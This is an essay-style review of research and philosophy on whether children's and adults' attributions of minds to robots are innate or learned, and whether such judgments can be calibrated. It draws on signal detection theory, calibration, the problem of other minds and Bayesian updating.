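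Heyes argues that children learn to understand minds from adults who already do, mainly through conversation. Her best evidence comes from a natural experiment in Nicaragua, where deaf people had developed a new sign language. The first group learned it when it had very few signs for mental states. A second group learned it later, when it had more. The first group were less likely to pass a false-belief test, even though they had had ten more years to observe other people.

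She also cites evidence that, at age 5, identical twins are no more alike in mind-reading ability than fraternal twins. This suggests that genes have little to do with why some 5-year-olds are better at it than others. It is weaker evidence about whether the ability itself evolved. For example, genes give nearly everyone two legs but explain few of the differences in how many legs people have.

Adults usually imitate a robot's movements less than a person's. In another experiment in Heyes's review, they imitated robots as much as people after brief training in which they made similar movements while watching the robot's. So experience can change an implicit response to a machine, at least for a while. But a person can copy a robot's movement without thinking that the robot meant anything by it.

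The most obvious difficulty for Heyes is that everyone seems to acquire mind-reading. In *Explaining Human Mind-Reading*, the philosopher Armin Schulz observes that relatively few cultures have had writing, while people in every culture read minds. Strickland and Jacob argue in *Why reading minds is not like reading words* that the theory is also circular, because to learn from a teacher, a child must recognise that the teacher intends to tell her something, which already requires some mind-reading. In a comment on their article, Dan Sperber says that teaching a creature with no means of representing thoughts to represent other people's thoughts would be like teaching colour vision to an animal that sees in black and white.

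Heyes replied that she meant informal teaching, in which adults talk about what people want and think, and arrange situations so that children meet easier mental states before harder ones. She is also more optimistic that a child can learn from a teacher before recognising the teacher's intentions. This answers part of the objection, since infants learn many things from people who aren't trying to teach them, but it doesn't explain how a child gets from noticing what people do to the idea that they have beliefs.

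### The dispute over infants

In some experiments, infants who cannot yet talk seem to expect a person to act on a false belief. This is hard for Heyes to explain, because nobody could have taught them about minds in conversation. Yet most children fail spoken tests of false belief until they are 4 or 5.

Strickland and Jacob think that infants and adults use a single, inherited mind-reading system. On their view, 3-year-olds fail the spoken test for other reasons. They may be unable to keep their own knowledge of where the moved object really is out of their answer, or they may misunderstand the experimenter's question.

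Heyes thinks that infants respond to simpler features of the scene, such as colour, shape and movement, rather than reading minds. She calls this "submentalizing". Chris Frith, who wrote a 2014 article with her on the cultural evolution of mind-reading, prefers a theory with two systems. One develops early and works quickly, and the other develops later and depends on culture.

Some evidence suggests that explicit and implicit mind-reading don't rely on a single system. According to Heyes, giving adults a second demanding task interferes with explicit mind-reading but not with the implicit kind. Some autistic people also pass explicit tests without showing the usual implicit responses. But Sperber suggests that autistic people may have the same ability as others and use it less often or less reliably. Attempts to repeat some of the infant experiments have also had mixed results, so it isn't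 yet clear how much there is to explain.

This dispute is about whether infants understand that a person can be wrong, so it does little to settle whether judgments about machines are learned. Infants could be born with the idea of a belief and still learn from those around them whether robots have beliefs. Or they might have to learn the idea, but then apply it to anything that shows cues they are innately disposed to respond to.

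### Revising a theory in the light of evidence

The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman are leading defenders of the theory-theory, the idea that children revise a theory of minds as they get new evidence. Heyes describes the child as a small scientist who forms hypotheses and tests them against what people do.

On this view, children start with a theory that works for people and find out where it fails for machines. The 6-year-old who tried to upset Alexa before deciding that it couldn't be upset was doing something like this. Children's own experience should therefore predict their judgments better than their age does.

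The order in which children come to understand different mental states gives the position some support. Strickland and Jacob describe research, co-authored by Wellman, in which children in Australia and the United States first grasped that people can hold different beliefs, and later that someone may not know something. Children in China and Iran grasped these in the opposite order. If the timetable were inherited, the order should be the same everywhere. However, Heyes's account can also explain the difference, since adults in these countries may talk to children about different things.

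The Nicaraguan signers are the strongest evidence against learning mainly by observation. If children learned about minds mainly by watching people, the signers with ten more years of watching should have done better. A theory-theorist could answer that conversation is also evidence, and that someone without it misses much of what other people think. That reply is reasonable, but it brings theory-theory close to Heyes's position.

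Research with robots also gives some support to the idea that children learn mind attribution from other people. Telling children that the robot Nao lacked a mind changed their answers much more than showing children how a robot works did. But the children who were told this also saw Nao fail, so some of the change may have come from their own observation.

### Evolved systems that learn

Dan Sperber and Lawrence Hirschfeld offer a way to combine evolution with learning. They think that the mind contains many specialised systems, or modules, several of which are "learning instincts" that guide what children learn about a particular subject. To explain how culture affects such a system, they distinguish two sets of things:

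- A module's **proper domain** is what it evolved to handle.
- Its **actual domain**, a term that Sperber introduced in 1994, is whatever meets the conditions that set it off.

Insect-eating birds can recognise wasps, which are dangerous to eat. They also avoid hover flies, which are harmless and good to eat but have evolved similar black and yellow stripes. The proper domain of the birds' wasp detector is wasps, but its actual domain also includes hover flies.

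People deliberately make things that trigger one another's cognitive modules. Human faces are the proper domain of face recognition, but portraits, caricatures and masks also trigger it. Sperber and Hirschfeld call such things a *cultural domain* of the module. These things often exaggerate the features the module responds to, as caricatures do.

A social robot fits this description. Whatever system people use to recognise minds evolved among people and animals, long before machines could talk. Robots enter its actual domain because their makers give them faces, voices and well-timed replies, as Sony's engineers did when they tried to give AIBO a "sense of life". This doesn't imply that people are mistaken about robots, because the proper domain depends on what our ancestors had to deal with, and even a machine that had a mind would be outside it.

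The distinction also suggests how people in different cultures could differ without any change in the module. In Sperber and Hirschfeld's example of a sacred tree, the tree's appearance leads people to think about it as a plant, but what others say about it and how they treat it lead people to think of it as having beliefs and desires. A memorial service for robot dogs could have a similar effect. Children who see adults hold such a service have an extra reason to think of a robot as having a mind, even if the robot's face and movements affect them just as they affect children elsewhere.

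Sperber and Hirschfeld's best evidence comes from biology. In one experiment, 4-year-olds heard about a newborn cow that grew up with pigs. The children overwhelmingly thought it would moo and have a straight tail. Children in several unrelated cultures reason about animals in much the same way, despite different traditions and experience of nature.

They also describe research with the Vezo of Madagascar, who say publicly that people belong to an ethnic group because of how they live, not because of their birth. Yet when Vezo adults heard about a baby raised by another group, they reasoned as if birth determined the baby's ethnic group. Vezo children did the same when the other group was very different from their own, but followed the public teaching when the two groups were similar. People can therefore sincerely repeat what their culture teaches and still reason differently. Survey answers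 from Japan and the United States about whether robots have minds may similarly reflect what each society teaches more than how its members think about a particular robot.

The weakness of this position is that it can accommodate almost any result. Its defenders can attribute judgments that are the same everywhere to the module and judgments that differ to local input. Sperber and Hirschfeld also acknowledge that they assume a modular mind and explore what follows, rather than argue for it. To make the position testable, its defenders would have to say in advance which things children should easily credit with minds and which they should find hard to, however much adults encourage them.

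Still, it may be closer than the fixed tracker to what most believers in innate abilities now think. Roige and Carruthers (2019), in *Cognitive instincts versus cognitive gadgets*, object that Heyes contrasts learned skills with rigid instincts, while mainstream nativists propose learning systems that are only partly specified at birth. Schulz thinks that people inherit some expectations about minds, and that stories, songs and social roles help them decide which expectations matter in a given case. If everyone knows who leads the hunt, for instance, they can more easily guess what the leader is thinking about when the group plans one.

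### Which findings separate the positions

"Mind attribution" covers several abilities, and each position gives a different account of where they come from. In outline:

| | Evolved detector | Cultural skill | Theory revision | Evolved learning system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to cues | Inherited, and much the same for life | Inherited attention to faces, voices and movement, which experience then shapes | An early starting point that evidence can change | Inherited, with some local settings |
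| Concept of a mind | Inherited, or separate from the detector | Learned from other people | Built and rebuilt by the child | Inherited in outline and filled in by experience |
| Which things have minds | At first, whatever gives the right cues | Learned from other people | Worked out from how things behave | Whatever gives the right cues, including cues that culture adds |
| Willingness to say so | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |

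The bottom row is the same throughout, so the answers people give in interviews and surveys do little to separate the positions.

Infants' early sensitivity to cues doesn't show which position is right either. Heyes, who gives culture the largest role, accepts that newborns prefer faces, voices and the movement of living things. She also thinks humans have an unusually strong inborn tendency to enjoy events that respond to their own actions. That tendency could help explain why infants pay attention to an object that beeps back at them, even if they have no idea of a mind.

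Evidence about how people conceive of minds is more informative. In five countries, children and adults separated thinking from bodily sensation but differed in where they put emotions. An evolved learning system would produce this mix of shared structure and local variation. Heyes and the theory-theorists can also explain the shared structure, because human bodies are similar everywhere and so give children similar evidence and adults similar things to talk about.

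Children's judgments about which things have minds are the clearest evidence against a tracker that works alone. As children get older, they attribute less mind to machines but no less to animals, and the decline is larger for a robot's feelings than for its ability to plan or remember. A change this selective requires people to know something about animals and machines. But their first impression may not have changed, because they could have learned to discount it just as selectively.

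Other results suggest that children don't simply repeat what adults tell them. An adult familiar with smart speakers would not have taught them their mistake about the two connected ones. The theory-theory and the evolved-learning position would both predict this mistake if children extend what they know about people to new kinds of things. Heyes could still say that children learned the idea of knowledge from adults and then applied it too widely.

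The robot-imitation experiment is the most direct evidence here that implicit responses can change, but it concerns movement. Nobody has yet shown such a change in a response that depends on treating a robot as something that sees or feels.

### Other explanations for the decline with age

Where judgments about machines change with age, something other than mind attribution may be developing. Children gain more control over their first reactions, learn biology, and find out what adults expect them to say.

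**Executive control** is the ability to hold back a first response and keep to a task. Strickland and Jacob use it to explain why 3-year-olds fail spoken false-belief tests, and it might also explain some of what children say about robots. A young child who sees a robot smile may want to answer that it is happy, while an older child may be better able to stop and think. Since this control depends partly on how mature the brain is, judgments could change with age even if children learned nothing new about machines.

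However, a child who stops herself from saying that a robot is afraid must have some reason to think it isn't, and executive control alone doesn't supply one. To explain Reinecke and colleagues' results, better control would also have to lower ratings of a robot's feelings faster than ratings of its self-control and sense of right and wrong, and it is unclear why it would. Greater control probably helps children use what they have learned. Similarly, experts' early ideas about living things reappear when they have to answer quickly. Researchers could test the role of control by checking whether it predicts judgments about robots among children of the same age.

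Biological knowledge should matter most for hunger and pain, so it may account for part of the decline in ratings of experience. Its relevance to fear or sadness is less clear. Severson and Carlson report that 3-year-olds already know that animals, unlike inanimate things, grow and breathe. Children of that age also understand that animals can have feelings and inanimate things can't. Yet slightly older children who deny that a robot is alive often say that it has emotions, so they apparently don't apply this rule to robots.

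Children also develop a basic theory of life too early for it to explain at least some of the decline. Carey and colleagues estimate that most children have one by 6 or 7, but in the Robovie interviews belief in the robot's feelings fell only between 12 and 15. Teenagers learn more biology, including what brains and nerves do, and might conclude that feelings need a nervous system. But the robot-dog study found no significant difference between the ages of 7 and 15, although the oldest children must have known far more biology than the youngest.

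Learning what adults expect could lower children's ratings of machines' minds without changing what they believe. Children may notice that adults smile when someone says a vacuum cleaner is sad, or that teachers correct them for saying so. Koban and Banks suggest that adults, too, may deny that a robot has a mind partly to avoid embarrassment. If this were the whole explanation, the decline with age should be smaller when children answer privately or when researchers infer their beliefs from their behavior.

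The available tests do not settle whether the variation shows that mind attribution is learned. Reinecke and colleagues' token game did not show a decline specific to the robot. Sweezy's prize for honest answers made no overall difference, but the children were probably too young to have learned that adults expect a "no". The same experiment would be more informative with 10- and 15-year-olds. If the prize led them to attribute more feeling to a robot, some of the decline would be in what they were willing to say rather than in what they believed.

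Researchers could also use the method from Madagascar and avoid asking about minds directly. They might tell children that a robot has spent a week alone in a dark cupboard and ask what it will do when someone opens the door. If an older child says that robots have no feelings but expects this one to hurry out and stay close to people, her stated view does not explain her expectation.

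## Whether a learned judgment can be corrected when the right answer is unknown

A girl who thinks at 5 that robots have feelings, and at 25 that they don't, has changed her mind, but she may not have corrected a mistake. Even if we could show that she learned the new view, rather than developed it simply by getting older, it could still be false, because people can learn false things.

It is easy to confuse the claims that judgments about machine minds can change, that they can change in response to evidence, and that they become more accurate. The last claim is the strongest. Recalibration requires only a lasting change, but calibration in the full sense requires a gain in accuracy, just as calibrating a thermometer brings its readings closer to the real temperature.

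Judgments can change for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people were far more likely to see a realistic humanoid robot as capable of independent action and emotion if it had eyes. Although eyes are a fair sign that an animal can see, they are a poor sign that a robot can feel, because a manufacturer can put them on anything. Even someone who reasons well from the evidence can be wrong, as when a juror trusts a planted fingerprint and convicts the wrong person.

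Accuracy also matters only if people mean their words as a claim. In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, Datteri (2025) sorts the ways people may understand a robot's mind, using categories from the debate over whether scientific theories describe real things. A realist who says that a robot is afraid means that the fear exists. A fictionalist speaks as if telling a story, an agnostic leaves the matter open, and an instrumentalist finds such talk useful for predicting what the robot will do. If robots feel nothing, the realist is wrong, but the instrumentalist's predictions may be just as accurate. A child could therefore correct a false belief and still say that the robot is sad. However, Datteri doubts that people can attribute a mental state without any commitment about what exists.

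### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they say yes. In this model, everything the girl encounters gives her an impression of a mind, weak or strong. Her impressions of humans vary around one average and her impressions of robots around a lower one, forming two overlapping bell curves of equal width. She says that something has a mind whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off, called her criterion.

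If humans have minds and robots don't, saying yes to a human is a hit and saying yes to a robot is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

In this invented example, the girl says at 5 that 95% of humans and 60% of robots have minds, so her d′ is 1.645 − 0.253, or 1.39. At 25, she still says yes to 95% of humans but to only 10% of robots, so her d′ is 1.645 + 1.282, or 2.93. If she had only become more reluctant to say yes, her criterion would have risen but the curves would have stayed where they were. A criterion high enough to reduce her yeses to 10% for robots would also reduce them to about 54% for humans.

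| | Says humans have minds | Says robots have minds | d′ if robots lack minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 5 | 95% | 60% | 1.39 |
| At 25, if she tells them apart better | 95% | 10% | 2.93 |
| At 25, if only her criterion has risen | 54% | 10% | 1.39 |

The adults in Reinecke and colleagues' research rated a human boy's mind slightly higher than children did, so general reluctance can't fully explain the real decline with age. But the girl might keep one criterion for humans and adopt a stricter one for machines, so a higher d′ doesn't prove that her impressions have changed.

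If robots do have minds, the same answers mean she became less accurate. Her yeses to robots were hits, and at 25 she misses 90% of robot minds instead of 40%. To calculate d′, we need something else that lacks a mind, such as a rock. If she says yes to 5% of rocks at both ages, and humans and robots count equally, her hit rate falls from 77.5% to 52.5% and her d′ from 2.40 to 1.71.

*Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains that estimating how far the two curves overlap requires knowing whether the signal was present. Experimenters usually know this because they control it. In *Generalization of multisensory perceptual learning*, researchers knew how many flashes there had been, so they could use the method to find out whether people had become better at telling one flash from several or had only changed their tendency to report several. With robots, the formula still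 measures how sharply someone distinguishes them from humans, but it can't show whether that distinction corresponds to a difference in who has a mind.

### What feedback a learner gets

Children can check many of their ideas about a machine's agency. A child who thinks a smart speaker will remember her favourite song can ask it to play "my favourite song" the next day. The children who expected each of two connected speakers to know only what it had heard could find their mistake by telling one speaker something and asking the other about it. These tests show whether a speaker remembers, in the sense of storing information and using it later, but not whether it is aware of remembering anything.

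Claims about experience rarely get a comparable test. A child who thinks a robot is afraid of the dark might predict that it will protest when someone puts it in a closet. Robovie did protest, but its operator was following a plan and would have made it protest whether or not it could feel fear. The protest should therefore hardly have changed anyone's mind.

We can often correct a judgment about another person's feelings by asking them. If a child thinks her friend is angry, the friend can say that she is only tired. But this relies on the friend having feelings and knowing what they are, and both are in doubt with a machine. In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026) explains why asking a chatbot doesn't help. Developers train language models to imitate human writing, which includes reports of feelings, and then usually train them further in how to talk about their own consciousness. The models'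 output sometimes even includes claims that they read a passage aloud to check how it flows.

Comșa concludes that a chatbot's statements about whether it is conscious are unreliable evidence, whether it says yes or no. The answer that convinced a 6-year-old that Alexa couldn't get upset mostly reflected what Alexa's makers had designed it to say.

This difference in feedback could help explain why adults continue to attribute agency to robots but little experience. Adults regularly see machines store information and plan routes, while their views about whether machines have feelings depend more on what other people think. If this explanation is right, people in different countries should differ more about robots' experience than about their agency. The evidence is mixed. In Castelo and Sarvary's survey, Japanese and American participants differed more about robots' consciousness than about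 robots' minds, but in Komatsu and colleagues' experiment, participants from the two countries differed about equally over experience and agency.

### The problem of other minds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes everyday doubt about what someone is feeling from radical doubt about whether anyone else feels at all. Feedback from a friend helps with everyday doubt. Many people take radical doubt seriously when it concerns robots, though few do when it concerns their friends.

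John Stuart Mill argued by analogy that other people probably have feelings, because they have bodies like mine and behave as I do when I have feelings. Critics objected that this generalises from a single case and that nobody could check the conclusion. In the philosopher A. J. Ayer's words, "telepathy is no better than the telephone" for checking it, because if I had your experience it would be mine.

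Both the child and the adult can use the argument from analogy. The child can point out that a robot behaves as she does when she is sad. Alec Hyslop, who defends the argument, warns that similar behaviour may have different causes. He relies instead on the principle that similar causes have similar effects, so bodily states like his should produce feelings like his in other people. An adult may therefore say that robots lack the bodily causes that make the inference safe for people. That is a good reason to think the child's inference is weak, but it doesn't show that robots feel nothing, because different causes may also produce similar effects.

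Other philosophers, including Robert Pargetter, argue that minds are the best explanation of what other people do. This reasoning can extend to animals that behave very differently from us. It works less well for robots because their behavior has a strong rival explanation, that people designed or trained them to behave this way. Still, we can explain how a machine came to behave as if it were sad without knowing what happens inside it when it does.

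### Checking an instrument without a standard

People can sometimes correct a judgment without an independent check on it. Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, gives the example of thermoscopes, early instruments for detecting heat. Scientists first checked them against how hot or cold things felt, although they knew that touch was often misleading. The two agreed in ordinary cases. But if you put one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then move both to lukewarm water, it feels cold to one hand and hot to the other. The same water can't be both, so touch must be wrong. Thermoscopes didn't have this problem, and scientists came to trust them more than touch.

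Michel argues that researchers can similarly improve their methods of detecting when a person is conscious of something. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees with the conclusion but thinks the bucket example makes this look too easy. In that example, touch gives contradictory results. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, consistently deny seeing things they can identify, so the conflict is between their reports and their behaviour. If both are equally good evidence, siding with either is arbitrary, as it would be if two equally reliable friends disagreed about whether it was raining.

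Mckilliam proposes looking for the best explanation of all the evidence together. For example, after imagining a green pattern, most people are more likely to see green first when each eye looks at a different pattern, but people who say they have no mental images show almost no such effect. Their pupils also don't respond to imagined brightness, and scary stories raise their skin conductance, a sign of fear, less than usual. If someone reported vivid images but showed none of the usual responses, and nothing had gone wrong with the tests, we would have reason to think she was mistaken about her own experience.

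This method starts from people's reports, which are usually good enough to reveal which things occur together. Researchers have no comparable reports from machines, so they have to extend what they know about humans and animals. Deciding how far they can extend it is much like a problem Galileo had with his telescope. His opponents asked whether the instrument produced the mountains he saw on the moon. According to Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, the philosopher Robert Cummins thinks the right response was to point the telescope at things of known size and shape. But another philosopher, Edouard Machery, notes that Galileo could check it only against objects on earth, such as towers, and that his opponents used this limitation against him.

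Irikefe discusses a method for checking an instrument when the right answer is unknown, which Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues call extrapolative calibration. It combines cases where we know the answer with a theory of how the instrument works. Galileo could trust his telescope's view of the moon if he had reason to think that it bent light from the moon the same way it bent light from a tower.

People's sense of who has a mind has worked well on other people, but we can't check it in the same way on robots. A theory of how this sense works still gives us reason to distrust it with robots. A baby's cry is a sign of distress because distress usually causes it, whereas a toy's cry may come from a timer. A child who judges the toy by its cry is therefore relying on a sign that is likely to fail, but this doesn't show that the toy feels nothing.

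The adult has a similar problem. She may think that only living things can feel, and this rule fits every case she is sure of. A second rule, that anything can feel if its parts process information in the right way, fits the same cases, because the only things known to process information that way have been alive. The two rules agree about people, dogs and rocks and disagree only about machines, so no number of familiar cases can show which is right.

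### When everyone around you agrees

As children grow up, their answers about robots become more like those of the adults around them. If children are learning from adults, we would expect this whether the adults are right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes the same difficulty with instruments. Several inaccurate measurements may agree because they share a bias, and averaging them won't remove it.

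A child's agreement with adults is good evidence that she has learned her society's views, but not that those views are accurate. Often they are. A child who learns from her parents that whales are mammals is relying, through them, on someone who examined a whale. When she learns that robots can't feel, she may be relying on people who know a lot about how robots work, but none of them has been able to check whether a robot feels anything.

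People who discover that their upbringing shaped their view may wonder whether to keep it. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, considers the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Having studied at Oxford gave him no reason to think the distinction was sound.

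Vavova thinks that learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief sometimes gives a person reason to revise it. It can't always do so, because irrelevant factors influence nearly everything we believe. But it does when it is evidence of a mistake, as when someone learns that a hypnotist gave her a belief about the capital of Maine. An American who learns that she might have rated robots' feelings higher if she had grown up in Japan has learned that her view may owe more to where she grew up than to what she knows about robots. This doesn't show that her view is false, but she should check whether she has better reasons for it. A Japanese person who thinks that robots may have feelings should do the same.

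Counting how many communities share a belief doesn't resolve such disagreements. Tiddy Smith argues that widespread belief in nature spirits among communities isolated from one another is strong evidence that the spirits exist. In *How to Debunk Animism*, Hendricks (2021) replies that the lack of widespread belief in such spirits is at least as strong evidence against them. Agreement is more impressive when people reach it independently, so agreement about robots would carry less weight than the agreement Smith describes, because people in many countries have seen the same films and used the same products.

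### Revising with indirect evidence

A more radical response is that there is no hidden fact to get right. Koban and Banks describe the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's proposal that a robot's status should depend on how it appears to people rather than on the properties it really has. If having a mind worked the same way, the child and the adult could both be right. But this is hard to accept about feelings. Comșa notes that doctors sometimes misdiagnose unresponsive patients whose brains show signs of awareness. If such a patient is in pain, how she appears to other people does not change that.

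Those patients also show how indirect evidence can correct a judgment. Their behaviour suggested they were unaware, but brain recordings gave a reason to think otherwise. For machines, Comșa describes a method that looks for mechanisms that theories of consciousness associate with experience in humans. Another combines evidence across many theories into an overall estimate. Both methods can help people revise a judgment, but the theories conflict, so the same machine may count as conscious under one but not another. Under some theories, only living things can be conscious, which would rule out current AI whatever its mechanisms. Comșa therefore considers agnosticism the only justified position.

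Comparisons with animals are useful but have similar limits. Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, thinks Michel has convincingly challenged the assumptions behind arguments that an animal must be conscious if it can learn in a way that requires consciousness in humans. The same caution applies to inferring that a robot lacks feelings because it lacks something that accompanies them in animals.

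The child and the adult should revise their views by the same rule. If the child concludes from a robot's cry that it is sad, and then learns that the cry plays on a timer, she should return to what she thought before she heard it. Similarly, if the adult denies that the robot feels only because she would be embarrassed to say otherwise, she should be less confident in her denial.

New evidence can also change both the child's and the adult's judgments while leaving them far apart. Suppose the child thinks there is an 80% chance that a machine can feel and the adult thinks there is a 5% chance, like the median American in Dreksler and colleagues' survey. Researchers then find a mechanism in the machine that is three times as probable in a machine that can feel as in one that can't. By Bayes' rule, the child should rise to about 92% and the adult to about 14%. If the mechanism were instead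 a third as probable in a machine that can feel, they should fall to about 57% and 2%. As such evidence accumulated, their starting points would matter less. But they would first have to agree on how much more or less probable each finding is if the machine can feel, and that depends on which theory of consciousness is right.
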